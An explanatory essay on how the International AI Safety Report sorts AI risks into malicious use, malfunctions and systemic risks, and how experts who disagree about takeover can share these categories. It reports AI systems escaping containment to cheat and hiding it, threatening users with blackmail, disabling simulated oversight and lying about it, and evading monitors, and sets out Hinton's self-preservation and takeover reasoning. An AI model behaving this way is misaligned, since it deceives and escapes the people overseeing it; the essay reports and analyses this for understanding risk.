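# Malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks: shared risk categories among AI experts who disagree

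## The International AI Safety Report and the experts behind it

The International AI Safety Report is a recurring scientific assessment of what general-purpose AI can do, what harm it may cause and how people can limit that harm. Governments asked for it at a summit at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chairs it, and more than 100 experts contributed to the latest edition, published in February 2026. Some of them see a serious chance that AI systems will escape human control, with consequences as extreme as human extinction. Others think people can keep control of AI without drastic measures and expect it to change society over decades, as electricity did.

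The International AI Safety Report sorts the risks into three categories. Malicious use is harm that a person intentionally causes with AI, such as fraud or a cyberattack. A malfunction is harm from an AI system's behaviour that its user did not intend, from a false answer to a loss of human control. Systemic risks come from the widespread deployment of AI, for instance through its effects on jobs.

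### History

The governments at Bletchley Park issued a declaration on "frontier" AI, meaning the most capable systems. As Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) recount, it linked these systems to particular safety risks, including misuse, problems of control and cybersecurity, and also recognised wider effects on human rights, fairness and privacy. The governments also agreed to support an international report on the science.

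An interim version, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024), followed in May 2024, in time for the next summit, in Seoul. It presented the work of 75 experts, including a panel of nominees from 30 countries, the European Union and the United Nations. The first full edition, *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), came out in January 2025, shortly before the AI Action Summit in Paris, and gave the number of experts as 96.

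Parts of the report were out of date by the time it was published. The writers had finished work on 5 December 2024, and before publication OpenAI shared early test results for its o3 model. It did better than any earlier model on several of the field's hardest tests of programming, abstract reasoning and science, and one result was a breakthrough that Bengio had until recently thought out of reach. In a chair's note at the front, Bengio asked readers to bear in mind that AI had become more capable since the team wrote its risk assessments. Shorter updates appeared in late 2025, between the full editions.

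The second full report came out in February 2026, ahead of the AI Impact Summit in India. Bengio and colleagues narrowed its scope to what they call emerging risks, those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. This excluded bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage, which all had sections in the 2025 edition. The writers pointed to a separate United Nations scientific panel as one body that would consider such broader concerns. The report kept the three risk categories, which had been chapter headings since the interim report.

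### General-purpose AI, AGI and loss of control

General-purpose AI is AI that can perform a wide variety of tasks. It includes the language models behind the chatbots people use every day, since one model can draft a letter, write a computer program and answer a chemistry question. It also includes AI agents, which are systems that plan and act towards a goal with little or no human oversight. A program that only plays chess is not general-purpose AI.

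Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is a possible AI that equals or surpasses humans on all or almost all cognitive tasks. The term has no agreed definition. Many people who write about AGI expect it to lead to superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human abilities on any conceivable task. The report is about general-purpose AI, so a contributor can accept that today's systems carry risks while denying that AGI will arrive soon, or that the term refers to anything.

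Loss of control means AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. It can be active, where the systems themselves undermine control, for example by hiding what they do or resisting shutdown. It can also be passive, where people hand over so many decisions that they can no longer take them back.

### The contributors

A writing group drafts the text. Senior advisers, most of them well-known researchers, review it, along with nominees of governments and international organisations and reviewers from companies and civil society. Arvind Narayanan of Princeton University, Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Gaël Varoquaux of Inria, the French computer science institute, have been senior advisers since the interim report. For the January 2025 edition, Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto became a senior adviser and Sayash Kapoor,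 Narayanan's colleague at Princeton, joined the writing group. The three risk categories were already in place when they joined.

In the interim report, Bengio and the other contributors wrote that they continued to disagree on questions "minor and major" about AI capabilities, risks and remedies, and they repeated this in January 2025. According to the interim report, researchers who disagree about the most severe risks, such as AI-enabled biological attacks or society losing control, often do so because they have different expectations about what society will do to limit the risks, how well those steps will work, and how rapidly AI will advance. Only the last of these expectations concerns the technology, so two experts could agree on every forecast of what models will be able to do and still disagree about the danger.

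### Experts who fear a loss of control

Bengio and Hinton helped pioneer the neural-network methods behind current AI, and both now warn about where it is heading. Bengio told AFP in September 2026 that humanity is "losing control" of the technology and that the world needs guardrails like those on nuclear arms (RTL Today, *'We're losing control,' AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio tells AFP*, 2026).

A week later, Bengio gave his reasons in *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*. He said that in recent months AI agents from leading companies had acted against their instructions. They had escaped containment to cheat on their tasks, launched coordinated cyberattacks, and altered their answers to hide the cheating. Bengio named three global threats: catastrophic misuse, concentration of power, and loss of control. He granted that the future remains uncertain and debated, and based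 much of his case on how severe the outcome could be. He argued that developers should have to convince independent experts that a system is safe to train as well as safe to deploy. But he also told the Council he was confident that people can create AI that demonstrably stays under human control.

Hinton, who won the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics, fears the subgoals that an AI system might set itself in pursuing a goal a person has given it. Ma (2026), in *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*, reported his example of an AI asked to reduce atmospheric carbon dioxide. In his view, a moderately intelligent agent would conclude that the best way is to get rid of people, while a really smart one would realise that people wanted less carbon dioxide because they want a better world to live in.

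More intelligence removes that error, but Hinton thinks the danger remains. A system with a mission has a reason to keep itself running, because it cannot complete the mission otherwise. A system much smarter than people will also often take control from them because that is how to get things done. This can happen without anyone intending harm. When a journalist asked Hinton in November 2026 whether AI might really exterminate humanity, he answered "a significant chance" (Kennedy, 2026, *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming*). He added that people could still do a great deal to prevent it but were not putting in nearly enough effort.

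### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor set out a rival view in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They use "normal" to mean that AI is a tool, that people can and should remain in control of it, and that keeping control requires neither drastic policies nor technical breakthroughs. They do not mean that AI is unimportant, since they also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies.

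Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between AI methods, AI applications and AI adoption, which move at different speeds. A better model is an advance in methods, but it changes little until somebody builds a useful product on it, and the product changes little until organisations adopt it, train their staff and rearrange their work. They therefore expect the large economic and social effects to take decades. They also expect people and organisations to hold most of the control, with a growing share of human work consisting of controlling AI. They present this as the median outcome, without giving probabilities. They warn that drastic interventions against a feared superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology.

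Later that year, in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) reduced the thesis to the claim that a long causal chain lies between a gain in AI capability and its effect on society, and that the benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, not when they develop it. People can intervene at each link in the chain. Many of the limits on an AI system's power lie outside the system, in law, in organisations and in the access people grant it, so it could not overcome them just by improving its own design.

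This is close to the center of the disagreement with Hinton, who expects a system far smarter than people to get past whatever stands in its way. The incidents of 2026 are also relevant. Ma described agents that broke out of supposedly secure training environments, and a coordinated attack by hundreds of agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. If harm can reach outsiders from a developer's own training environment, the line between development and deployment protects less than Narayanan and Kapoor's thesis suggests. They could reply that people decide what an agent in training can reach, and can decide differently. Neither the incidents nor this reply settles whether developers will manage to confine much more capable agents.

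### Three doubts behind the word "sceptic"

People often call Narayanan and Kapoor AGI sceptics. The label covers at least three doubts, and a person can hold any of them without the others.

One doubt is about whether AGI is near. In the interim report, Bengio and the other contributors recorded a similar split, with some experts thinking a slowdown by far the most likely course and others thinking extremely rapid progress possible or likely. New results can weaken this doubt, as o3's did. Someone who holds it may still fear AGI, expecting it only in fifty years but thinking it will be very hard to control.

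A different doubt concerns the concept. Narayanan and Kapoor make the case in AI Snake Oil's *AGI is not a milestone*, an essay of May 2025 in what was then the name of their newsletter. They sort the many definitions of AGI by what each one measures, and find a fault in every group:

- Some definitions rest on impact, such as outperforming humans at most economically valuable work. That is a fact about the world as much as about the machine, and no laboratory can test for it. Whether an AI can replace a medical researcher depends partly on whether society lets AI systems run large experiments on patients.
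- Others rest on internals, such as whether a system truly understands causes. Researchers can hardly observe this, and they keep finding that systems can pass the tests meant to stand in for it without having humanlike internals.
- The most common definitions rest on behaviour in controlled settings, usually scores on benchmarks. Developers can build systems that beat a benchmark and are of little use in practice.

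Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that people could recognise AGI only in retrospect. They do not deny that AI is becoming very capable. They think it reasonable enough to call o3 a kind of AGI, and take this as a sign that calling a system AGI settles few questions.

In their AI Snake Oil essay, Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that an AI would bring the consequences people predict, even if it met some agreed definition. They distinguish capability, the capacity to solve specified tasks correctly, from power, the ability to change the environment. Capability is a property of the system, but the system's power depends on what people connect it to and allow it to do. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore reject the idea of a critical point in AI development after which humanity could no longer stay in control.

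One objection is that a capable enough system could acquire power nobody gave it by deceiving or persuading its overseers. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that companies have strong business reasons not to deploy AI without adequate oversight, and that regulation can strengthen those reasons. That answer depends on people behaving sensibly under competition, which Bengio doubts. He told the Security Council that the companies could slow down, but that nobody should count on it. Narayanan and Kapoor also concede that they could be wrong about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, and they want early warning of it.

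AI progress up to December 2026 has moved the dispute from capability towards effects and control. As recently as February 2026, Bengio and colleagues estimated that agents could reliably complete coding tasks that would take a human programmer about half an hour. Agents can now reliably complete much longer tasks. The best-known sceptics among the contributors now expect fast progress too, and argue mainly about its consequences.

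Rishi Bommasani of Stanford University has, like Kapoor, served in the report's writing group. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan call advanced AI transformative, expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, and take recursive self-improvement seriously enough to plan regular tests for it. But they see a widening gap between what AI can do on tasks with easily checked answers and on open-ended ones. In their first trials, expert reviewers rejected the research papers that AI agents had written. Their main claim is that the pace of society's transformation will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on progress in AI. They fault AI executives who expect superintelligence to remove every obstacle, and they find the same assumption among some of the industry's fiercest critics, who see slower AI progress as the main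 way to keep society safe. They prioritise resilience, society's ability to absorb harm and recover from it, and treat alignment, the work of making AI systems behave as people intend, as one defence among many.

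## The three categories and how risks are sorted into them

Bengio and colleagues present the three categories as a way to analyse different mechanisms of harm, so one category can include risks that differ in likelihood and severity. A humiliating fake video and a deliberately released virus both count as malicious use, because in each case somebody uses AI to hurt people. Bengio and colleagues add that including a risk does not imply that it is likely or severe, or that governments need to act on it.

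### Definitions

The glossaries of the two full editions define malicious use in almost the same words. Both definitions depend on the intention of the person using the system.

Both glossaries define a malfunction as a system's failure to operate as its developer or user intends, resulting in harmful or incorrect outputs or some disruption. The developer's and user's intentions can conflict. If a fraudster tricks a chatbot into writing a scam email that its developer trained it to refuse, the chatbot does what its user wants but not what its developer wants. Read literally, the definition makes this a malfunction. Bengio and colleagues nevertheless treat AI-assisted scams as malicious use, so one has to ask whether a risk involves malice before asking whether it involves a malfunction.

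The risk chapter of the 2026 edition defines malfunctions more broadly, to include systems that "fail or behave in unexpected and harmful ways". Unexpected behaviour, unlike failure, does not imply a standard that the system falls short of, so this definition can cover conduct that no developer thought to specify or forbid.

In their glossary, Bengio and colleagues define systemic risks by how the harm arises as well as by widespread deployment. AI changes how people behave, how organisations work or how society is structured, and the harm comes from that change, not directly from what the AI can do. If a million people each get a false medical answer from a popular chatbot, deployment is widespread, but each person is harmed by the answer itself. Under the glossary's definition, this is a malfunction, though it would be a systemic risk if widespread deployment were the only criterion.

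### A sorting test

Put in order, the definitions give a test of three questions:

1. Does a person intend the harm? If so, it is malicious use.
2. If not, does the harm come from how an AI system behaves, against the wishes of its developer or user? If so, it is a malfunction.
3. If not, does the harm come from wide deployment, through changes in what people, organisations or societies do? If so, it is a systemic risk.

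A risk may fit none of the three categories, which Bengio and colleagues call "not exhaustive or mutually exclusive".

The first question is enough to classify deepfake fraud as malicious use. A deepfake is AI-generated audio or video of people saying or doing things they didn't, and a scammer might use one to imitate an executive's voice and get an employee to transfer money. Bengio and colleagues mention executives who authorised transfers of millions to fraudsters. Scammers also call parents and other relatives, posing as a loved one. In one study they cite, listeners mistook AI voice clones for the real speaker 80% of the time. That figure measures how well the software works. The fraud involves no malfunction, and a more reliable voice generator would make it easier.

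When a patient describes a symptom to a chatbot and receives confident but wrong advice, this is a malfunction, because nobody wanted the patient to have that advice and the harm comes from the system's behaviour. Bengio and colleagues report a study in which models gave potentially harmful answers to 19% of medical questions, although leading models can pass medical exams.

Whether a risk counts as a malfunction also depends partly on what users expect. In the January 2025 edition, Bengio noted that people often do not know the limits of an AI product, sometimes because of misleading advertising. In the interim report of May 2024, Bengio and the other contributors had gone further and described "product functionality issues", which arise from confusion or misinformation about what a system can do. These included tasks that no system could do and false claims by sellers. A model that performs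 exactly as its engineers expect can therefore be classed as a malfunction if somebody sells it for a job it cannot do.

Sorting job loss takes all three questions. A publisher might start translating its manuals with AI and stop hiring freelancers. It wants cheaper translations and doesn't intend to harm translators, and the system translates as it should, so the harm comes from adoption. One lost contract would hardly be a risk to society, but employment or wages could fall if many firms did the same. Bengio and colleagues give an estimate that general-purpose AI could affect about 60% of jobs in advanced economies and 40% in emerging ones. The early evidence they report is mixed. Demand for freelance writing and translation has fallen, and so has employment among early-career workers in some of the most affected occupations. However, studies in the United States and Denmark found no link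 between an occupation's exposure to AI and its overall employment.

Under the test, job loss is a systemic risk only if "intend" means aiming at the harm. An employer who replaces staff with software usually foresees the harm to them, so if foreseeing it were enough, much ordinary business would count as malicious use.

Only people's intentions count in this test. If an AI system hid its actions from its overseers to keep pursuing a goal, and no person had wanted it to do so, that would be a malfunction, however purposeful the behaviour looked.

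### Two yardsticks

Malicious use requires intent to cause harm, while a malfunction causes harm that no one intended. Systemic risks differ from both in the scale of their cause. They arise from a whole society's adoption of the technology, rather than from one person with a tool or one faulty system.

Intent and scale are independent, so there are four possible combinations but only three categories. Some harm is both intended and society-wide, as when someone floods a country with fabricated news until people stop trusting any source. Under the test, this counts as malicious use only because the question about intent comes first, and it would count as systemic if the question about scale came first.

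The definitions therefore allow a risk to fit more than one category. The scheme can still be useful, just as a library can shelve a book on the history of medicine under either history or medicine. But the choice of category then depends on which aspect of the risk someone wants to emphasise, so two people can classify a risk differently even if they agree about the risk itself.

### What each category contained in each edition

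The categories kept their names while their contents changed. The table lists the risks that had a section of their own.

| Category | Interim report, May 2024 | First full edition, January 2025 | Second edition, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | Fake content that harms individuals; disinformation and manipulation of public opinion; cyber offence; dual-use science | Fake content that harms individuals; manipulation of public opinion; cyber offence; biological and chemical attacks | AI-generated content and criminal activity; influence and manipulation; cyberattacks; biological and chemical risks |
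| Malfunctions | Product functionality; bias and underrepresentation; loss of control | Reliability; bias; loss of control | Reliability; loss of control |
| Systemic risks | Labour market; global AI divide; market concentration and single points of failure; environment; privacy; copyright | Labour market; global divide in AI research and development; market concentration and single points of failure; environment; privacy; copyright | Labour market; human autonomy |

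The malicious use category changed least. The interim report's section on "dual-use science", meaning research that can serve both medicine and weapons, covered biology because Bengio and the other contributors judged that there was too little scientific work to assess chemical, radiological or nuclear risks. The January 2025 edition added chemical weapons. No edition has had a section on radiological or nuclear weapons.

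The systemic category lost the most sections when the report narrowed to emerging risks, going from six to two. One of the two, on human autonomy, is new. Bengio and colleagues define human autonomy as people's ability to form their own beliefs and goals and act on them. They cite early evidence that reliance on AI tools can weaken critical thinking, and that people tend to trust automated outputs without enough scrutiny. They also discuss AI companions, which are apps that simulate a personal relationship. These apps have tens of millions of users, a small share of whom show signs of growing loneliness.

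After these changes, loss of control is one of eight risk sections in the third edition, compared with one of thirteen in the first two. Its category shrank from three sections to two.

Passive loss of control also moved from malfunctions to systemic risks. In January 2025, Bengio described both active and passive loss of control under malfunctions, though most of that section dealt with the active kind. In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues restrict the section to active scenarios and refer readers to the discussion of human autonomy, under systemic risks, for the passive kind. The sorting test also places passive loss of control there, because it can occur without anyone intending harm or any system misbehaving, and is caused by how widely people rely on AI.

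Some causes of harm have never belonged to any of the three categories. In the interim report, Bengio and the other contributors separated risks from "cross-cutting risk factors", conditions that contribute to several risks at once. These included slow regulation and competition, which gives developers an incentive to release products quickly and may lead them to manage risks less carefully. The later editions moved competition to the chapters on managing risk. Readers who consider the race between companies the main danger will therefore not find it in the list of risks, although it affects almost all of them.

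### "Systemic risk" in European Union law

In the glossaries of both full editions, Bengio and colleagues warn that the European Union's AI Act uses "systemic risk" in a different sense. In the Act, the term means a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models" that has a significant impact. In the report, it means a risk that arises from society's use of AI rather than directly from the capabilities of a model.

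The law applies the label to particular models. It presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations, whatever its effect on society so far. In 2025 the European Commission published the *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a voluntary guide to complying with the Act. The Code names four systemic risks that developers of such models must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber offence; harmful manipulation; and loss of control.

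The 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report places the Code's four systemic risks in its other two categories. It lists weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation as malicious uses, and active loss of control as a malfunction. Job loss, the first of the report's own systemic risks, is not among the Code's four. A company's statement that it has assessed its model for systemic risk under EU law may therefore not cover employment.

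### Where other schemes put an AI takeover

An AI takeover, in which AI systems take power away from people, is the most extreme form of active loss of control. The International AI Safety Report classifies it as a malfunction, along with ordinary unreliability. The category therefore ranges from a chatbot inventing a reduced fare for bereaved passengers to a scenario that some experts think could end in human extinction.

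One technical reason to keep small failures and catastrophes in the same category is that both may come from the same kind of error. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location. It had learned a goal that fitted its training but was wrong. This failure is harmless in a game, but experts who fear a takeover worry about the same kind of error in a much more capable system.

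The argument against putting ordinary failures and an AI takeover in the same category is that they respond differently to progress. Bengio and colleagues report that many ordinary failures, such as invented facts, have generally become less common as systems have improved. A takeover would require more capable systems, including ones that can plan over long periods and evade oversight. Better AI may therefore reduce ordinary failures while making the risk of a takeover more dangerous. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this difference by separating severe loss of control from present-day cases of unintended behaviour, but they place both in sections of the same category.

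A week before the Bletchley summit, the UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (2023) published the discussion paper *Capabilities and risks from frontier AI*. It sorted the risks into societal harms, misuse and loss of control, and discussed cross-cutting risk factors separately. Loss of control covered both people handing over control and AI systems actively reducing it.

The interim report came out about six months later, with a secretariat from the same government, and its structure looks like a rearrangement of the UK paper's. Misuse became malicious use. The UK paper's three societal harms were split up, with labour market disruption placed under systemic risks, bias under malfunctions, and damage to the information environment under malicious use, in the section on disinformation. Loss of control, which had its own heading in the UK paper, became a section within the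 new category of malfunctions. Whatever the motive for that move, a reader who finds loss of control implausible can now accept all three headings and dispute one section, instead of having to reject a whole heading. The drawback is that readers who consider takeover the gravest danger can't tell from the headings that the report covers it.

The idea of a third category, structure, beside deliberate misuse and technical failure is older than either document. In *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019), Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe argued that focusing on misuse and accidents means looking only at the last step before the harm, when a person misused the technology or a system did something unintended. They wanted people to consider earlier causes too. After an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, for example, one could ask why the engineers had switched off its emergency brake, and part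 of the answer was pressure to compete.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe's scheme has no separate category for AI takeover. An AI that acted against its makers' wishes would count as an accident, just as it counts as a malfunction in the International AI Safety Report. But their "structure" category is broader than the report's systemic risks, because it covers both how AI changes society and how social conditions make accidents and misuse more likely. A takeover that followed from a reckless race between companies would be an accident with a structural cause, so someone trying to prevent it would have reason to work on the race as well as on the AI.

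Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah et al., 2025), which Dafoe co-wrote after joining the company, divides risks into misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks. It splits the 2019 scheme's accidents into mistakes and misalignment. In a mistake, the AI system does not know that its action will lead to harm its developer did not intend, whereas in misalignment it knows that it is doing something the developer did not intend.

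This separates takeover from ordinary failure but does not give takeover its own heading. Misalignment also includes much smaller matters. The false medical answer, for example, is a mistake if the system has the medical facts wrong, but misalignment if the system has the right answer and gives a wrong one because users prefer it. Shah and colleagues make this distinction because they group risks by what would help against them. Ordinary testing and careful deployment can catch many mistakes, but a system that conceals information may pass the tests.

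The distinction is only as reliable as the methods available for finding out what a system knows. Bengio and colleagues avoid this problem by defining the capabilities relevant to loss of control, such as deception, purely by a system's observable outputs and their effects. People who doubt that AI systems know anything can still use these definitions, but they are less helpful for telling a lie from an error.

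*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Dan Hendrycks, Mantas Mazeika and Thomas Woodside, 2023) gave takeover the most prominent place. It divides catastrophic risks into four categories, which are malicious use, an AI race, organisational risks and rogue AIs. In an AI race, competition pushes companies and countries to deploy unsafe systems or cede control to them. Organisational risks are catastrophic accidents that stem from human error and poor safety practices. Rogue AIs pursue goals of their own, so people fail to control them.

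This scheme covers only catastrophes, so it excludes failures such as a single false medical answer. The rogue AI category therefore isn't diluted by ordinary failures, or made easier to accept by them. Anyone who thinks takeover is implausible must reject one of the four categories. The scheme also makes competition a category, whereas the International AI Safety Report leaves it outside its categories. Mazeika later joined the writing group for the interim report and the January 2025 edition, so at least one contributor to those reports had previously chosen a quite different arrangement.

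*The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery et al., 2024) describes a database, based at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, of risks that researchers collected from dozens of earlier classifications. It sorts these risks in two ways. The first is by cause, using three questions: whether a human or an AI system brings about the harm, whether the harm is intentional, and whether it arises before or after deployment. Each question also has an "other" answer for unclear cases.

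In this scheme, an AI system can have intentions. A takeover by a system pursuing its own goals would count as intentional harm by an AI, and a false medical answer as unintentional harm. The scheme can therefore distinguish the two without giving each its own category. It also avoids the mixed criteria of the International AI Safety Report, because the answer about intent doesn't determine the answers to the other two questions. However, none of the three questions concerns scale, so job loss is harder to classify. Employers decide to adopt AI, AI systems do the work, and the harm appears only when many employers have made the same choice.

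Slattery and colleagues' second classification sorts risks by subject and groups the same danger with different risks. One of its seven subject areas, "AI system safety, failures, and limitations", has separate subdivisions for AI that pursues goals in conflict with human goals or values and AI that lacks capability or robustness.

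## What each category asks a reader to believe

The argument for each risk in the three categories rests on several premises and fails if any of them is false. Biological weapons, loss of control and job loss, one risk from each category, depend on very different premises. Bengio and colleagues name three factors behind loss of control. The premises listed for the other two risks are reconstructed from the relevant chapters, which don't set them out as formal arguments.

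### Biological weapons

The argument that AI makes a biological attack more likely has four premises:

1. An AI model gives competent help with making or releasing a dangerous pathogen.
2. Somebody wants to do this and tries.
3. The help removes an obstacle that would otherwise have stopped them.
4. Safeguards fail, both in the model and outside it.

None of these premises is about general intelligence or an AI's own goals. The wish to do harm comes from a person, and a model could be good at virology and poor at everything else. Bengio and colleagues also discuss specialised tools trained on biological data, such as those that design proteins. One survey they cite found that only 3% of 375 such tools had any safeguards.

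Uplift is the added ability that AI gives a person to carry out a harmful task, beyond what they could have done without it. A model that explains a laboratory procedure as well as a good teacher would may still provide little uplift. The person might have found the same explanation with a search engine, and they would still need equipment, regulated materials and practical skill.

### Loss of control

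Bengio and colleagues' three factors supply the first three premises of this argument. The fourth makes explicit that people would try to stop what was happening:

1. AI systems gain capabilities sufficient to undermine human control.
2. They have a propensity to use those capabilities harmfully.
3. People deploy them where they have, or can gain, the access to do so.
4. Countermeasures fail, because nobody notices in time or nobody can stop the systems.

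The premise about capabilities is partly about general intelligence. Bengio and colleagues think a system would need several abilities in combination, such as making long-term plans, evading oversight, persuading people and copying itself to other computers. It would need a much wider range of abilities than a model that helps with virology, though it need not be AGI, because it would not have to match humans at every cognitive task.

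The premise about propensity is the one that involves an AI's own goals. But Bengio and colleagues point out that a person could design or instruct a system to undermine control. Such a system would need no goals of its own.

The premise about deployment concerns human decisions. Bengio and colleagues describe three features of a deployment: how critical the AI's connected systems are, what resources it can reach, and what it is allowed to do. A customer service chatbot has few opportunities to copy itself, whereas an agent that manages cloud computing has many.

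People who find a catastrophe implausible may reject different premises. Bengio and colleagues report that some argue AI systems will never develop the necessary capabilities, while others argue that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour first. These premises are linked, however, because monitoring is more likely to fail when a system is better at hiding what it does.

Anthropic already assesses its models against similar conditions. Its September 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, a document about the model and its tests, describes a threat from misaligned systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that can act on their own and conceal their actions. Anthropic judged that this threat applies to Mythos 5.1, but did not think the model raised the risk above the level of its August assessment. For an earlier model, Mythos 5, it had called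 the risk of significantly harmful outcomes very low, but higher than for models before April 2026. A developer can therefore accept that current systems partly meet the conditions on capability and access and still think the outcome very unlikely.

The other section on malfunctions, about reliability, requires a reader to believe much less. An AI system makes a mistake, somebody relies on it, and nobody corrects the mistake in time. Hardly anyone disputes that this happens.

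### Job loss

The argument that AI will reduce employment or wages has three premises:

1. AI systems can do much of the work that people do for pay, at lower cost.
2. Employers adopt the systems and use them to replace workers.
3. Too little new work appears to make up for the loss.

AI's effect on jobs depends on more than its capability. Bengio and colleagues cite a review in which AI usually raised productivity by 15% to 30% in workplace experiments. If a translation agency's staff work faster, the agency can take on more clients or employ fewer translators, depending on demand.

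Adoption has been rapid but uneven. In the United States, 30% of workers used general-purpose AI at the end of 2024, and by the middle of the next year 46% did, while adoption in many poorer countries remained below 10%. There is also some early evidence of new work. One study of freelancing found that demand for machine learning programming rose by 24% after ChatGPT's release.

None of the three premises concerns an AI's goals. Whether they concern general intelligence depends on how large a loss someone predicts. Software that can only translate is enough to put translators out of work. But Bengio and colleagues report that economists who expect wages and employment to fall significantly across the economy have in mind AI that surpasses people at nearly all tasks. It could also do most of the newly created jobs, so these economists do not expect new work to make up for the losses. Such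 AI comes close to the definition of AGI, although the labour markets chapter does not use the term. The dispute about AGI can therefore arise in the systemic category too, even though that category contains no scenario of machines taking over.

### Two invented readers

The table compares two invented readers: a sceptic whose position is close to that of Narayanan and Kapoor, and an expert concerned about AI takeover who shares Bengio and Hinton's fear of losing control of AI. Endorsing a chapter here means accepting it as a fair account of the evidence and the disagreements.

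| Premise or chapter | General intelligence or an AI's goals? | Sceptic | Takeover-concerned expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology: the model gives competent help | No | Accepts | Accepts |
| Biology: somebody wants to do harm | No | Accepts | Accepts |
| Biology: the help removes a real obstacle | No | Doubts, and asks for trials | Accepts, or expects it soon |
| Biology: safeguards fail | No | Accepts for some, but expects others to hold | Accepts |
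| **Chapter on biological and chemical risks** | | Can endorse | Can endorse |
| Control: sufficient capabilities | General intelligence, in part | Accepts some of the capabilities, but doubts that they give an AI power | Accepts for future systems |
| Control: harmful propensity | An AI's goals, in most versions | Accepts that systems misbehave, but doubts that they pursue lasting goals | Accepts |
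| Control: enabling deployment | No | Expects people to limit access | Expects competition to widen access |
| Control: countermeasures fail | No | Rejects | Thinks it a serious possibility |
| **Chapter on loss of control** | | Can endorse as an account of an open dispute | Can endorse, perhaps as too cautious |
| Jobs: AI can do the work | General intelligence, if the loss is economy-wide | Accepts for many tasks | Accepts, eventually for nearly all tasks |
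| Jobs: employers replace workers | No | Accepts, but expects it to take decades | Accepts, and may expect it within years |
| Jobs: too little new work | General intelligence, if AI can do the new work too | Doubts | Thinks it likely once AI surpasses people at most tasks |
| **Chapter on labour markets** | | Can endorse | Can endorse |

The sceptic doubts at least one premise in every argument but can still endorse every chapter, because the chapters describe how well the evidence supports a risk and where experts disagree, without requiring readers to accept the conclusion. For loss of control, whether the sceptic can endorse the chapter depends heavily on its exact wording.

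Other sceptics would fill in the table differently. Someone who doubts only that AGI is near might reject just the premise about sufficient capabilities, and only for the coming years. Someone who thinks AGI is an unsound concept might object most to the idea of a machine that surpasses people at "nearly all tasks". They might therefore object more to the economists' predictions than to some of the chapter on loss of control.

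### Engineering faults or early warnings

Sceptics and experts concerned about AI takeover can both accept the category of malfunctions while explaining the same events differently. Bengio and colleagues mention an early version of a leading chatbot that sometimes threatened its users, telling one that it could blackmail and hack them. A sceptic can regard this as an engineering fault, like a car that accelerates when the driver brakes, while an expert concerned about takeover may see an early and feeble form of a system turning against people. Bengio and colleagues call the chatbot misaligned in the sense that nobody intended these outputs, and say it is unclear whether such cases foreshadow anything worse.

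A laboratory experiment can be read in the same two ways. Researchers gave models a goal and told them to achieve it "at all costs". Some models disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and made false statements about it when confronted. A sceptic can say that the models did roughly as instructed, and that a better instruction would have prevented this. An expert worried about AI takeover can reply that people will always give imperfect instructions, and that a more capable system would carry them out more effectively.

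If malfunctions are ordinary faults, better training and testing should make them rarer, as has happened with invented facts. If some of them are early forms of loss of control, the visible cases might also become rarer, but only because systems got better at passing tests. Bengio and colleagues report some evidence for that worry. Models more often recognise when they are being tested, and penalising behaviour that evades oversight can lead them to produce outputs that get past the monitors without doing what the developers wanted. A fall in detected faults would therefore not show by itself which explanation is right.

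### General-purpose AI and behavioural definitions

The term "general-purpose AI" avoids a dispute about AGI. A system can count as general-purpose AI no matter how badly it performs some tasks, so readers can discuss what it can do without first deciding whether it has reached a human level, or whether such a level makes sense. The term would also cover a superintelligence, so readers who expect very different systems can still use it.

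The other dispute is about machine minds. Words such as "deception" and "awareness" usually imply beliefs and intentions. Bengio and colleagues include both in their list of capabilities relevant to loss of control. They define deception as "behaviour that systematically produces false beliefs in others", and situational awareness as the ability to access and use information about the system itself, how people can modify it, or the context of its deployment. They add in a note that these definitions make no assumptions about consciousness, sentience or subjective experience. An observer can check whether a model behaves differently when a prompt looks like a test without knowing whether the model has experiences.

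Behavioural definitions can be too broad. If a chatbot consistently gives the wrong date for a battle, it systematically produces false beliefs in the people who ask, so it deceives them under the definition in the list, although most people would call this an error. Bengio and colleagues' glossary has a narrower definition, which adds that deception is "in pursuit of some goal". This excludes the wrong date but makes the definition depend on goals again.

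Misalignment can also be read in more than one way. The glossary defines it as a propensity to use capabilities in ways that conflict with human intentions, values or norms, which a sceptic can read as a tendency in behaviour. Elsewhere in the same edition, Bengio and colleagues write that misaligned systems "have goals" that conflict with what people intend. A sceptic can accept this too, in the weak sense that a chess program has the goal of winning. An expert concerned about takeover may use "goal" to mean something that stays the same across situations and gives the system a reason to resist shutdown. Experts with these different views can use the definitions to describe the same experiment, but they still disagree about how the system will behave in situations nobody has tested.

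### Whether misuse is neutral ground

Misuse is neutral between the two readers only in the sense that no premise in the argument about biological weapons concerns AGI or an AI's goals. People have disputed the premise that AI removes a real obstacle almost as persistently as they have disputed takeover.

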